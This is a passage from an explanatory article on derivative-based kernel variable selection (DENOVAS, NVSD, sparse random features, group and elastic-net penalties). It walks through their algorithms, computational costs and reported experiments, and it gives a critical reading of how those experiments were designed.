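For the lasso, this second move has a one-line formula. Each weight moves towards zero by a fixed amount and stops at zero if it would otherwise cross it. No such formula exists for derivative norms, because the derivative functions of different inputs overlap. Adding a derivative function to flatten the forecast with respect to letters on day B also changes its slope with respect to barometer fall on days A and C.

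DENOVAS therefore solves the second move with an inner loop. It writes the correction $g - h$ as a combination of derivative functions, with a block of $n$ coefficients for each input, and improves these coefficients by gradient steps. After each step it scales back any block whose root mean square exceeds $\tau/\sigma$. The outer loop extrapolates from the last two functions to speed up progress. Rosasco and colleagues prove that after $t$ outer steps the objective is within a constant times $1/t^2$ of its minimum, if the inner loop's accuracy improves quickly enough as $t$ grows.

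When the two loops stop, the derivative norms of dropped inputs are small but typically not zero, so the selection rule uses the blocks from the inner loop. In the exact solution, if an input's block is strictly inside its limit of $\tau/\sigma$, the input's derivative norm is zero. The lasso left letters out of the weather model by the same rule. With an approximate solution, the block has to be below the limit by some margin. The margin in the proof depends on the smallest nonzero derivative norm of the exact solution, which the user doesn't know, so in practice the cut-off is partly a judgement.

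DENOVAS then refits by training an ordinary kernel ridge regression on only the selected inputs. The derivative penalty flattens the predictor along the selected inputs as well as the dropped ones, and the refit removes that side effect. All the prediction errors reported in the DENOVAS paper are for the refitted model.

### The three updates of NVSD

Gregorová and colleagues found a way to avoid the inner loop. Their algorithm, NVSD (Nonlinear Variable Selection based on Derivatives), handles the same penalty in its lasso-like version, NVSD(L), and needs only small changes for grouped and elastic-net penalties. It stacks all the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ into one vector $\omega$. The slopes at the training points are linear in these coefficients, so a matrix $Z$, which depends only on the kernel and the data, gives all $nd$ of them as $Z\omega$. NVSD then introduces a separate copy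 of the slopes, $\varphi$, and solves

$$\min_{\omega,\varphi}\ E(\omega) + \frac{\tau}{\sqrt n}\sum_{a=1}^{d}\|\varphi_a\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Z\omega = \varphi.$$

Here $E(\omega)$ is the average squared error plus $\nu\|f\|^2$, and $\varphi_a$ is the block of $n$ slopes for input $a$. The derivative norm for input $a$ is the length of this block, $\|\varphi_a\|_2$, divided by $\sqrt n$.

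The copy looks redundant, but it separates the two difficulties. The error depends on $\omega$ and is smooth. The penalty depends on $\varphi$, where each input has its own block and no blocks overlap. The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) exploits this by repeating three updates:

1. Choose $\omega$ to minimise $E(\omega) + \frac{\kappa}{2}\|Z\omega - \varphi + \lambda\|_2^2$. This fits the data while keeping the predictor's real slopes near the copy, and it amounts to solving a system of linear equations.
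2. Choose $\varphi$ to minimise the penalty plus $\frac{\kappa}{2}\|Z\omega - \varphi + \lambda\|_2^2$. This shrinks each block of the copy and sets some blocks to zero.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\lambda + Z\omega - \varphi$. The vector $\lambda$ keeps a running total of the mismatch between the slopes and their copy, so a mismatch that persists counts for more in the next round.

The constant $\kappa$ sets how heavily a mismatch counts.

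The second update has a simple formula. Write $v_a$ for input $a$'s block of $Z\omega + \lambda$. The best $\varphi_a$ points in the same direction as $v_a$, because any other direction would increase the mismatch without lowering the penalty. Only its length $r$ is left to choose, and it minimises $\tau r/\sqrt n + \frac{\kappa}{2}(r - \|v_a\|_2)^2$. The answer is $r = \|v_a\|_2 - \tau/(\kappa\sqrt n)$, or zero if that is negative. Equivalently,

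$$\varphi_a = v_a\left(1 - \frac{\tau}{\kappa\sqrt n\,\|v_a\|_2}\right)_+,$$

where $(u)_+ = \max(0,u)$.

With four training points and $\tau = \kappa = 1$, the threshold is $1/\sqrt4 = 0.5$. Suppose the block for letters is $(0.3, -0.2, 0.1, 0.2)$, which has length 0.42. The bracket is $1 - 0.5/0.42 \approx -0.18$, so its positive part is zero and all four slopes become exactly zero. If the block for the barometer is $(1, 2, 2, 4)$, its length is 5 and the bracket is 0.9, so the block shrinks by a tenth to $(0.9, 1.8, 1.8, 3.6)$. The length of the whole block determines whether its slopes become zero, so even a slope of 0.1 would have stayed nonzero in the barometer's block.

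The paper misprints the positive part in this formula as $\min(0, v)$. Implemented as printed, the formula would delete the barometer's block and keep the letters' block with its signs reversed.

The copy $\varphi$ contains exact zeros, but the predictor uses $\omega$, and its actual slopes $Z\omega$ match $\varphi$ only to within the algorithm's stopping tolerance. NVSD still has a practical advantage over DENOVAS, because the user can read the selected variables directly from $\varphi$ without choosing a cut-off.

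Gregorová and colleagues report that NVSD(L) outperformed DENOVAS throughout their synthetic experiments, and attribute this to the exact second update. That is plausible, but some of the gap in accuracy could also come from how the settings were searched. For any setting of NVSD(L), there is a setting of DENOVAS with the same objective. When $\nu$ is positive, that objective has a single minimiser, so both algorithms would return the same function if they ran long enough. But both papers fix $\nu$ and search over $\tau$, and lowering $\tau$ also weakens the RKHS penalty in DENOVAS but not in NVSD. The two searches therefore compare different sets of models.

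### How well DENOVAS selects and predicts

Rosasco and colleagues tested DENOVAS on simulated data, where the relevant inputs are known. They measured selection error as the average of the share of relevant inputs the method missed and the share of irrelevant inputs it kept. An error of 0.5 is no better than chance.

The choice of kernel made the largest difference, and a kernel that was too rigid did more harm than one that was too flexible. In one experiment, the outcome was the product $x_1x_2$ plus noise, and 18 other inputs were irrelevant. With a linear kernel, the selection error stayed at 0.5 regardless of sample size, because over a symmetric range neither input has any linear association with the product. Polynomial kernels of degree 2 and above can express the product, and with them the error fell as the sample grew. Higher degrees did somewhat worse than degree 2, but degrees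 4, 5 and 6 performed almost identically.

The next experiment varied the number of inputs from 10 to 40 and the number of relevant inputs from 2 to 6, with an outcome that combined all the pairwise products of the relevant inputs. The sample size needed to reduce the selection error to 10% depended more on the number of relevant inputs than on the total number. This is encouraging for problems where only a few of many inputs matter.

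In another experiment, the researchers kept three relevant inputs out of ten and varied the number of terms in the polynomial that generated the outcome. DENOVAS performed about equally well throughout, while a lasso over all 66 polynomial terms got worse as the true formula grew longer. This fits the design of the penalty, which applies to each input rather than to each term. It also counts against the explanation that adding relevant inputs matters because it makes the formula more complicated (two inputs have one pairwise product and six have fifteen). The experiment covers a narrow range, though, because three inputs allow at most nine terms of degree one or two.

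The weight $\nu$ of the RKHS norm needed little tuning. In a problem with 4 relevant inputs out of 20, values below 1 gave poor selection and poor predictions. At 1 and above, the results were stable, with a slight decline at the largest values. Larger values also made the algorithm faster.

The comparison with other methods used four designs, with inputs uniform on $[-2,2]$. Each method had 100 points for training and another 100 for choosing its settings.

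| Design | Inputs | Relevant | Outcome before noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 40 | 4 | $\sum_{a} x_a^2$ |
| Two-way | 40 | 4 | $\sum_{a<b} x_a x_b$ |
| Three-way | 40 | 3 | $(x_1x_2x_3)^2$ |
| Radial | 20 | 2 | $\frac1\pi(x_1^2+x_2^2)\,e^{-(x_1^2+x_2^2)}$ |

Simpler methods did well when their assumptions matched the data. Multiple kernel learning, which fits a sum of one-input functions, compared favourably with DENOVAS on the additive design, where the true function was such a sum. The lasso over polynomial terms also compared favourably with DENOVAS on the two-way design, where it had fewer than 1,000 terms to search. DENOVAS was significantly better than the other methods on strongly nonlinear outcomes, most clearly on the radial design.

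The radial function is shaped like a ring, zero at the centre, highest at distance 1 and close to zero again further out. No sum of one-input functions has this shape. In the plotted example, DENOVAS reproduced the ring from 100 noisy points, while the additive methods did not. DENOVAS used a Gaussian kernel and most of the other methods used polynomials of degree 4, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of variable selection. Kernel ridge regression used the same Gaussian kernel with all 20 inputs and also did worse than DENOVAS, so selection explains at least part of the advantage.

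The evidence that DENOVAS improves predictions is weaker on real data. Rosasco and colleagues used seven standard data sets with 5 to 32 inputs, on subjects such as Boston house prices, census records, aircraft control and breast cancer. They trained on 150 points from each set, except for breast cancer, where they used 60. DENOVAS beat all the other selection methods on several sets, but on most it predicted about as well as kernel ridge regression with all the inputs. On the stock-price data it kept almost every input, and the researchers concluded that the task was not really a selection problem.

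The methods also used different kernels here. DENOVAS and kernel ridge regression used Gaussian kernels, and the others used polynomial or related ones. When the researchers ran DENOVAS with several kernels, the Gaussian did best on most of the data sets, so much of DENOVAS's lead over the other selection methods may come from the kernel. On most of these data sets, the selection itself shortened the list of inputs while keeping accuracy about the same. A shorter list is useful, but with real data nobody could check whether it was right.

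### The cost of all those slopes

The similarity table in kernel ridge regression has $n^2$ entries. The derivative penalty also needs the inner products between all the derivative functions, and the full matrix has $(n+nd)^2$ entries. At 8 bytes per entry, it grows like this:

| Training points | Inputs | Unknown coefficients | Full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 648 bytes |
| 100 | 40 | 4,100 | 0.13 GB |
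| 1,000 | 100 | 101,000 | 82 GB |
| 5,000 | 18 | 95,000 | 72 GB |
| 50,000 | 18 | 950,000 | 7,220 GB |

With 1,000 points and 100 inputs, ordinary kernel ridge regression needs only 8 MB for its kernel values. Doubling either the number of points or the number of inputs roughly quadruples the size of the full matrix. The third and fourth rows match two tests by Gregorová in which DENOVAS ran out of memory with 32 GB available.

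NVSD is also slow to train, and Gregorová and colleagues acknowledge that it is slower than DENOVAS. Solving the linear system in its first update exactly would take on the order of $(nd)^3$ operations, so they solve it approximately by gradient descent, taking more steps in later rounds. Each step still takes on the order of $(nd)^2$ operations, or ten billion for 1,000 points and 100 inputs.

Some of this cost comes from the implementation. For the Gaussian kernel, the inner product of two derivative functions is

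$$\left\langle(\partial_a k)_{x},(\partial_b k)_{x'}\right\rangle = k(x,x')\left(\frac{2\delta_{ab}}{\gamma^2} - \frac{4(x_a-x'_a)(x_b-x'_b)}{\gamma^4}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ab}$ is 1 if $a=b$ and 0 otherwise. Every entry is a similarity multiplied by a simple expression in the coordinates. A program can therefore multiply the matrix by a vector without ever storing it, in about $n^2d$ operations instead of $n^2d^2$. That would bring the 82 GB down to a few megabytes and make each step about 100 times cheaper. DENOVAS and NVSD both build the large matrices in advance. Even with this shortcut, though, the cost would grow with the square of the number of training points, as it does for any method that compares all pairs.

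### Random features

Gregorová, Ramapuram and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale Nonlinear Variable Selection via Kernel Random Features*, avoid the comparison of pairs altogether. They start from a technique that Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht published in 2007. Many kernels, including the Gaussian, are averages of products of cosine waves, so a random sample of $D$ waves gives an approximation:

$$k(x,x') \approx \frac1D\sum_{j=1}^{D} z_j(x)\,z_j(x'), \qquad z_j(x) = \sqrt2\cos(\omega_j^{\top}x + b_j).$$

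The program draws the frequencies $\omega_j$ from a distribution determined by the kernel, and draws the shifts $b_j$ uniformly between 0 and $2\pi$. A predictor is a weighted sum of the $D$ waves, and fitting it means solving $D$ linear equations, however many training points there are.

It would be natural to keep the derivative penalty and apply it to this smaller model, but that fails. Each wave depends on every input, and a weighted sum of 300 such waves generally can't be flat in letters at 300 or more training points unless all its weights are zero. The random-features method therefore drops the derivative penalty. It gives each input a learned weight $\theta_a$, which multiplies the input before it enters any of the waves:

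$$z_j(x) = \sqrt2\cos\left(\sum_{a=1}^{d}\varepsilon_{ja}\,\theta_a x_a + b_j\right),$$

where the $\varepsilon_{ja}$ are random draws that stay fixed during training. If $\theta_a$ is zero, input $a$ disappears from all the waves at once. The algorithm, called SRFF (sparse random Fourier features), alternates between solving for the weights of the waves and adjusting the input weights by gradient steps. It keeps the input weights non-negative with a fixed total, which encourages zeros.

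According to Gregorová, the first of these steps takes $nD$ operations to generate the waves and $D^3$ to solve the equations. Setting up the equations takes a further $nD^2$, which is the largest of the three when there are more points than waves. With her choice of $D = 300$ and 50,000 training points, the setup takes 4.5 billion operations, less than half as many as one NVSD descent step with 1,000 points and 100 inputs. Most importantly, the number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of training points.

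The drawback of learning input weights is that the objective is not convex. It can have several local minima, and the alternating steps may stop at one that is not the global minimum. DENOVAS and NVSD each have a single best solution, and their algorithms provably approach it.

Gregorová tested SRFF on three simulated problems. The table gives the root mean squared error on new data, and the last three columns compare SRFF with a model that always predicts the average.

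| Inputs | Relevant | Always predicting the average | SRFF, 1,000 points | SRFF, 50,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5 | 0.283 | 0.272 | 0.255 |
| 100 | 5 | 2.224 | 1.603 | 1.273 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.677 | 0.478 | 0.206 |

None of the other sparse kernel methods she tried could handle the larger samples. On the first problem, with 50,000 points, SRFF searched 50 penalty strengths within two hours on a laptop. On real data from an ore-processing plant, with 50,000 training points and 21 inputs, its error was 0.716, compared with 0.856 for the same kind of random features without learned input weights.

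DENOVAS finished only on the first problem in the table, and only with 1,000 points. In that problem, the outcome was $\sin((x_1+x_3)^2)\,\sin(x_7x_8x_9)$ plus noise. With 1,000 points, DENOVAS and SRFF both had an error of 0.272, and both selected $x_7$, $x_8$ and $x_9$ but missed $x_1$ and $x_3$. With the larger samples, SRFF also found $x_1$ and $x_3$. Its predictions were still poor, because its error of 0.255 was about two and a half times the noise, and its squared error was only about a fifth lower than that of always predicting the average.

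## Grouped and correlated inputs

The derivative penalty of DENOVAS has a separate term for each input, regardless of how the inputs are related. A forecaster may have pressure, temperature and humidity readings from each of six weather stations, or two barometers in the same house whose readings almost always match. Gregorová and colleagues designed two more NVSD penalties for such cases.

### The group penalty and the elastic net

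When the inputs fall into known groups, such as one group per weather station, NVSD(GL) replaces the sum of derivative norms with

$$\sum_{\text{groups } g} p_g\,\ell_g, \qquad \text{with} \quad \ell_g = \sqrt{\sum_{a \in g}\|\partial_a f\|_n^2}.$$

Here $p_g$ is the number of inputs in group $g$, and $\ell_g$ combines their derivative norms into one length. The user supplies the groups, which must not overlap. This penalty takes one square root per group instead of one per input, as DENOVAS does, so the inputs in a group drop out together. It suits a user who believes that the inputs in a group are either all relevant or all irrelevant. Huang and Zhang proved for linear models that grouping improves on the lasso when this belief fits the data well (*The Benefit of Group Sparsity*, 2009).

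When some inputs are correlated but nobody can list the groups in advance, NVSD(EN) uses

$$R^{EN}(f) = \mu\sum_{a=1}^{d}\|\partial_a f\|_n + (1-\mu)\sum_{a=1}^{d}\|\partial_a f\|_n^2,$$

with $\mu$ between 0 and 1. The first sum can set derivative norms to zero, as before. The second is smaller when several inputs share an effect than when one input carries all of it. This penalty therefore suits a user who believes that few inputs matter and that inputs with overlapping information should share the credit.

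*Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net* (Zou and Hastie, 2005) introduces the original linear method and also gives "belief" a literal meaning. A penalised fit is the most probable set of weights if someone assumes, before seeing the data, that the weights come from a particular distribution. For ridge regression that distribution is a bell curve, and for the lasso it has a sharp peak at zero. The elastic net's distribution is a compromise between them.

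Both penalties need only small changes to the NVSD algorithm. In the earlier example of its second update, the letters' slopes $(0.3, -0.2, 0.1, 0.2)$ all became zero, while the barometer's slopes $(1, 2, 2, 4)$ shrank by a tenth. If the user puts both inputs in one group, the joint block has length 5.02 and the threshold doubles to 1, so every slope shrinks by a fifth. The letters' slopes become $(0.24, -0.16, 0.08, 0.16)$, and letters stay in the model because they share a group with the barometer.

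The factor $p_g$ is a little unusual, since the standard group lasso for linear models uses $\sqrt{p_g}$. With $\sqrt{p_g}$, a group of four inputs, each with a derivative norm of 1, adds 4 to the penalty, the same as four separate inputs under the lasso. With NVSD's factor it adds 8, which makes large groups harder to select. This had little effect in the NVSD experiments because the groups were equal or nearly equal in size.

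### Two nearly identical inputs

Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are readings from two barometers that agree on every day in the data. The predictors $x_1$, $x_2$ and $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ then make the same predictions. The table gives their penalties, with $\mu = 0.5$ for the elastic net and both barometers in one group for the group penalty. The last column is the squared RKHS norm for a linear kernel.

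| Predictor | Lasso penalty | Elastic net | Group penalty | Squared RKHS norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2)$ | 1 | 0.75 | 1.41 | 0.5 |

The lasso penalty is 1 for all three. The elastic net penalty for the average is $0.5\times1 + 0.5\times(0.25+0.25) = 0.75$, so the elastic net keeps both barometers. The group penalty also favours the average.

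The choice of penalty therefore helps determine which inputs people will say the model uses.

The RKHS norm can break the tie too. Because the two barometers' readings are identical, swapping their roles in a predictor changes neither the error nor the sum of derivative norms. With a Gaussian or polynomial kernel, it doesn't change the RKHS norm either. When the RKHS norm has positive weight, there is only one best predictor, so it must depend on both barometers in the same way. NVSD(L) therefore keeps both or drops both, even though its derivative penalty alone doesn't break the tie.

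Real duplicates are rarely exact, and then small accidents in the sample matter. Take two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.95, and suppose their covariances with the outcome are 1.00 and 0.97 in one sample and 0.97 and 1.00 in the next. A linear model that minimises the average squared error plus a penalty gives these weights:

| Penalty | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso, $\lvert w_1\rvert + \lvert w_2\rvert$ | 0.50 and 0 | 0 and 0.50 |
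| Lasso plus $0.02\,(w_1^2+w_2^2)$ | 0.46 and 0.03 | 0.03 and 0.46 |
| Elastic net with $\mu = 0.5$ | 0.33 and 0.27 | 0.27 and 0.33 |

The lasso selects completely different inputs from one sample to the next, although its two sets of predictions have a correlation of 0.95. With a very small squared penalty term added, it selects both inputs but gives one of them almost no weight. The elastic net divides the weight fairly evenly between them.

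Zou and Hastie likewise say that the lasso tends to pick one input from a highly correlated group and "does not care which one is selected". *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) treats this tendency as well established and assumes it in its analysis. For the elastic net, Zou and Hastie prove that if two inputs have correlation $\rho$ and weights of the same sign, the difference between the weights, divided by the sum of the absolute outcomes, is at most $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}/\lambda_2$, where $\lambda_2$ is the strength of the squared term. With $\lambda_2 = 1$, this limit is 0.32 at a correlation of 0.95 and zero for exact duplicates. The theorem assumes that both inputs have nonzero weights, so it doesn't guarantee that both will be selected. Gregorová and colleagues do not prove a corresponding limit for derivative norms.

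They say that the interaction between the RKHS norm and the sparsity penalties is "not yet fully clear", and that results usually change little with $\nu$, the weight of the RKHS norm. The second row of the table above is a reason for some caution when inputs are correlated, because a tiny squared term can change the list of selected variables while barely changing the predictions. They also ask whether the elastic-net version needs the RKHS norm at all, since its penalty is already strongly convex. The penalty is strongly convex in the slopes at the training points but not in the function as a whole, so $\nu$ has to stay positive here too, as in DENOVAS.

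Whether a method should keep two correlated barometers depends on the purpose of the list of selected inputs. Someone deciding which instruments to buy needs only one. Zou and Hastie had gene data in mind, where a biologist who finds one gene in a pathway wants to see the others too.

*High-Dimensional Feature Selection by Feature-Wise Kernelized Lasso* (Yamada, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2012) introduced HSIC Lasso. The method builds a table of similarities between all pairs of data points for each input separately, and another for the outcome. It then uses a lasso with non-negative weights to approximate the outcome's table by a weighted sum of the inputs' tables. It tends to select inputs that depend strongly on the outcome and to drop those that largely duplicate a selected input.

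### Three simulated tests

Gregorová and colleagues compared the NVSD versions with HSIC Lasso, DENOVAS, kernel ridge regression on all inputs, and SpAM (a sparse additive model). Each of their three designs has 18 inputs, and only inputs 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 are relevant.

- **E1, known groups.** The inputs are independent and come in six groups of three. The outcome adds up all ten cubic terms in $x_1, x_2, x_3$ (such as $x_1^3$, $x_1^2x_2$ and $x_1x_2x_3$) and all ten in $x_7, x_8, x_9$.
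- **E2, correlated pairs.** The outcome is $(x_1+x_2+x_3)^3 + (x_7+x_8+x_9)^3$. Inputs 1 and 7 have a correlation of 0.95, as do 2 and 8, and 3 and 9. The irrelevant inputs are also correlated in pairs.
- **E3, repeated measurements.** There are six hidden quantities, and the inputs are three noisy measurements of each. The outcome is $10r^2e^{-2r^2}$, where $r^2 = z_1^2+z_3^2$ combines two of the hidden quantities.

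All three outcomes also contain a little noise. The researchers trained each method on 30 to 110 points and averaged the results over 50 replications. After selection, they refitted every sparse kernel method with ordinary kernel ridge regression on the selected inputs, so the prediction errors reflect which inputs each method selected more than the quality of its penalised predictor.

They measured selection error with the Tanimoto distance between the selected set $S$ and the true set $T$. This is the number of inputs in exactly one of the sets divided by the number in at least one:

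$$d(S,T) = \frac{|S|+|T|-2|S\cap T|}{|S|+|T|-|S\cap T|}.$$

Kalousis, Prados and Hilario (2006), in *Stability of feature selection algorithms*, used one minus this distance to measure how similar two selections are. A perfect selection scores 0. With six relevant inputs, missing one gives $1/6 \approx 0.17$ and adding a wrong one gives $1/7 \approx 0.14$. Keeping all 18 inputs gives $12/18 \approx 0.67$. These scores can't be compared with the selection errors in the DENOVAS paper, where chance performance was 0.5.

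The table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) with 110 training points, followed by the selection error in brackets. The first row follows from the formulas above and gives a sense of scale.

| Method | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average | 14.6 (1.00) | 39.4 (1.00) | 0.68 (1.00) |
| Kernel ridge regression | 9.80 (0.67) | 18.04 (0.67) | 0.50 (0.67) |
| SpAM | 7.75 (0.58) | 26.03 (0.46) | 0.46 (0.59) |
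| HSIC Lasso | 5.68 (0.32) | 7.67 (0.32) | 0.43 (0.44) |
| DENOVAS | 11.78 (0.73) | 11.20 (0.26) | 0.50 (0.41) |
| NVSD(L) | 7.13 (0.32) | 7.35 (0.29) | 0.34 (0.23) |
| NVSD(GL) | 2.41 (0.11) | not tested | 0.31 (0.14) |
| NVSD(EN) | not tested | 3.29 (0.08) | 0.30 (0.16) |

The new penalties give large gains in E1 and E2. In E2, the elastic net's selection error of 0.08 means about one wrong input in every two runs, and its prediction error is less than half the lasso version's. With only 30 points, its prediction error of 17.53 and selection error of 0.35 are much higher, but still the lowest in the comparison.

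The group penalty's prediction error in E1 fell from 6.34 with 70 points to 1.94 with 90, probably because a cubic polynomial in six inputs has at most 84 coefficients, so 90 almost noise-free points can determine it once those inputs are correctly selected. A cubic polynomial in all 18 inputs would have up to 1,330 coefficients. With 110 points the prediction error rose slightly to 2.41, as the selection error rose from 0.05 to 0.11.

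The advantage is smaller in E3. With 110 points, both new versions had a prediction error of about 0.30, compared with 0.34 for NVSD(L). With 30 points, all three had about the same error as SpAM. The elastic net did about as well as the group penalty here without being given the groups, which is the paper's best evidence that it can use correlation between inputs by itself.

In E2, keeping both members of a relevant pair improves predictions. A method that kept only one input from each relevant pair would have a selection error of 0.5, and the best possible predictor from those three inputs would have an RMSE of about 8.2. HSIC Lasso and NVSD(L) both had lower errors than that, so they must have kept both members of a pair in at least some runs.

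The designs also favour the new penalties. In E1 the groups given to NVSD(GL) match the true formula exactly. If each group had contained one of the six relevant inputs, no selection of whole groups could have scored better than 0.67, the score for keeping everything. In E2 the inputs in each pair are either both relevant or both irrelevant. The experiments never pair a relevant input with an irrelevant near-copy, a case in which spreading importance across both would lead to selecting the irrelevant one.

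Tuning was also easier than it would usually be in practice. The researchers chose the penalty settings on a separate set of 1,000 points, at least nine times as many as they used for training. The large tuning set helps the elastic net most because it has an extra setting, $\mu$. Someone with only 110 labelled points would have to use some of them for tuning.

The other methods ran with their default settings, which may explain some of the weaker results. DENOVAS did worse in E1 than a method that keeps every input. NVSD(L) didn't always beat the older methods, and HSIC Lasso predicted better than NVSD(L) in E1 at all five sample sizes.

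### Real data without known groups

Gregorová and colleagues then used five real data sets with no obvious groups, training on 100 points from each. The table gives the RMSE, with the average number of selected inputs in brackets.

| Data set | Inputs | Kernel ridge | HSIC Lasso | NVSD(L) | NVSD(EN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 10 | 4.00 | 4.02 (6.12) | 3.96 (8.20) | 3.93 (8.06) |
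| Computer activity | 21 | 12.27 | 9.39 (8.26) | 8.43 (3.78) | 7.88 (4.58) |
| Concrete strength | 8 | 8.70 | 8.73 (5.88) | 8.67 (7.36) | 8.70 (7.98) |
| Energy efficiency | 8 | 1.83 | 1.19 (5.08) | 1.50 (7.26) | 1.20 (6.66) |
| F16 elevators | 17 | 5.10 | 9.07 (0.00) | 4.81 (14.06) | 4.67 (13.00) |

The elastic net succeeded most clearly on the computer activity data, where it used fewer than five of the 21 inputs and reduced the error by about a third compared with kernel ridge regression. On the concrete data it kept an average of 7.98 of the eight inputs over 50 runs, so it removed one input in one run. The researchers concluded that a shorter list brought no advantage there, but HSIC Lasso had nearly the same error with about six inputs, which would help anyone who wanted a short list.

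The elastic net had the lowest error on the elevators data, though it kept 13 of the 17 inputs. HSIC Lasso selected no inputs in any of the 50 runs. That looks like a problem with its settings or the scale of the data, so its error of 9.07 is not a useful comparison.

Nobody knows the true set of relevant inputs for these data, so the experiment cannot show whether any list is correct. The average list size also doesn't show whether the lists agree, since two runs that each select five inputs may have none in common. Kalousis and colleagues point out that redundant inputs make this more likely, because quite different selections can then lead to the same predictions. Their similarity score would have measured agreement between runs, but the NVSD paper reports only the list sizes.

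### Where the "prior knowledge" came from

To test the group penalty on real data, Gregorová and colleagues had to invent groups. For airfoil noise, concrete strength and robot-arm kinematics, they put the real inputs in one group and shuffled copies of them, which have no relation to the outcome, in another. For the other two data sets, they built the groups from the inputs that NVSD(EN) had selected most often in the previous experiment.

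| Data set | Source of the groups | Inputs | Kernel ridge | NVSD(L) | NVSD(GL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | Shuffled copies | 10 | 5.08 | 4.45 (4.76) | 4.16 (5.00) |
| Concrete strength | Shuffled copies | 16 | 10.34 | 9.58 (8.16) | 8.79 (8.00) |
| Kinematics | Shuffled copies | 16 | 2.07 | 2.03 (13.58) | 1.96 (11.84) |
| Computer activity | Earlier selections | 21 | 12.27 | 8.43 (3.78) | 7.43 (5.84) |
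| F16 elevators | Earlier selections | 17 | 5.10 | 4.81 (14.06) | 4.76 (13.82) |

The paper concludes that the method can use "prior knowledge" to select better inputs and predict significantly better than the methods without groups. NVSD(GL) did get better results, but neither source of groups resembles what an expert would know in advance.

With shuffled copies, the task is to recognise which half of the inputs is useless, and the grouping already separates the halves. Success does not show which real inputs matter, since they all share a group. On the concrete data, adding the copies raised the error of kernel ridge regression from 8.70 to 10.34. The group penalty reduced it to 8.79, which is no better than using the original inputs without selection.

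Even this separation failed for kinematics about half the time. The group penalty can select only 0, 8 or 16 inputs there, so an average of 11.84 means it kept all the shuffled copies in at least 24 of the 50 runs.

Groups built from earlier selections are circular in a different way, because they pool selection outcomes from all replications on the same data set and so may draw on data that some replications used for testing. On computer activity, the group version reduced the elastic net's error from 7.88 to 7.43. On elevators, its error was 4.76, slightly worse than the 4.67 of the elastic net that supplied the groups.

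### What a selected group shows about its members

If the group penalty drops a group, it sets every member's derivative norm to zero. If it keeps a group, at least one member has a nonzero norm, but any of the others may contribute almost nothing. Once one member has a nonzero norm, the penalty acts on the others much as a ridge penalty would, so it rarely sets their norms to exactly zero. Seeing "station 3" on the list of selected groups therefore doesn't establish that its humidity reading matters.

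*A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* (2010) proposes adding an ordinary lasso penalty to the group penalty in linear models. The combined penalty can drop whole groups and also individual members of the groups it keeps. The same sum would make sense with derivative norms, although the NVSD experiments do not include it.

The size of a group's penalty can also mislead, because it ignores how the members' effects combine. Take two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.95. The predictors $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ have the same derivative norms and group penalty, but the first has a variance of 3.9 and the second only 0.1, because the two effects in $x_1-x_2$ nearly cancel. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features* (2025) measures a group's importance by the average absolute size of its joint contribution. In its experiment with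 two conflicting inputs, this importance fell as their correlation rose and reached zero when the correlation was perfect. This measure is therefore a better guide to how much a group moves typical predictions, while the group penalty is more informative about what would happen if only one of the two inputs changed.

### Finding the structure from data

Recent methods try to learn the groups instead of requiring the user to specify them. *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery* (2025) presents a method that learns groups from the inputs alone. In its simulations, ten informative inputs formed two clusters and the rest were noise. The method nearly always recovered both clusters as long as the user allowed no more groups than the data needed, one for each cluster and one for each noise input. When the user allowed more, it split the informative clusters into smaller groups.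 The paper describes this as reasonable, but it means that a group's boundaries can depend on the user's limit as well as on the data.

In *Kernel-Based Sparse Additive Nonlinear Model Structure Detection through a Linearization Approach*, Ebrahimkhani and Lataire (2025) look for a different kind of group, one whose inputs act together in the function. Their kernel method first penalises the largest slope in each input to remove inputs, and then penalises the second derivatives $\partial^2 f/\partial x_a\partial x_b$. If this derivative is zero everywhere for every pair of inputs from different groups, the function is a sum of separate parts, one for each group. In a simulated system with six candidate inputs, the first step correctly identified the two that had no effect. For highly correlated inputs, they suggest combining their approach with the group and elastic-net penalties from NVSD.

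*SelectPFN* (2026) makes the prior belief explicit, using a neural network to approximate Bayesian variable selection. In one of its settings, the prior first fixes a set of active inputs and then draws a random function that is a sum of one-input terms and at most one two-input term. The paper proves that, with probability 1, such a function depends on every active input. The active set therefore excludes idle members, whereas the group penalty allows them in any group it keeps.

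## Whether the predictor really ignores the inputs it drops

A list of selected inputs implies that changing any other input would leave the prediction unchanged. DENOVAS and NVSD do not enforce this directly, because their penalties use the predictor's slopes only at the $n$ training points. When an input drops out, the predictor's slope with respect to that input is zero at those points but may not be zero elsewhere. Gregorová and colleagues accordingly describe the sparsity patterns that NVSD learns as patterns "over the training set".

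The three-day weather model shows how weak this guarantee can be. Suppose we keep kernel ridge regression with its earlier settings but require the slope in letters to be exactly zero on all three days, which is the most a derivative penalty on letters could achieve.

| Barometer | Letters | Ordinary fit (mm) | Zero letter slopes on all three days (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 (day A) | 0.07 | 0.07 |
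| Steady | 1 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Falling | 0 (day B) | 1.84 | 1.82 |
| Falling | 1 (day C) | 1.86 | 1.84 |
| Falling | 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The constraint removes most of the bump between days B and C, lowering the forecast at half a letter from 2.11 mm to 1.78 mm. But one letter on a steady day still adds 0.39 mm, and three letters still cancel almost all the forecast rain on a falling day. The forecast therefore depends on the number of letters even though the derivative norm for letters is exactly zero. More training days would fill some of the gaps, but with 20 or 40 inputs most possible days are far from every training day.

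### Why a Gaussian-kernel predictor uses every input

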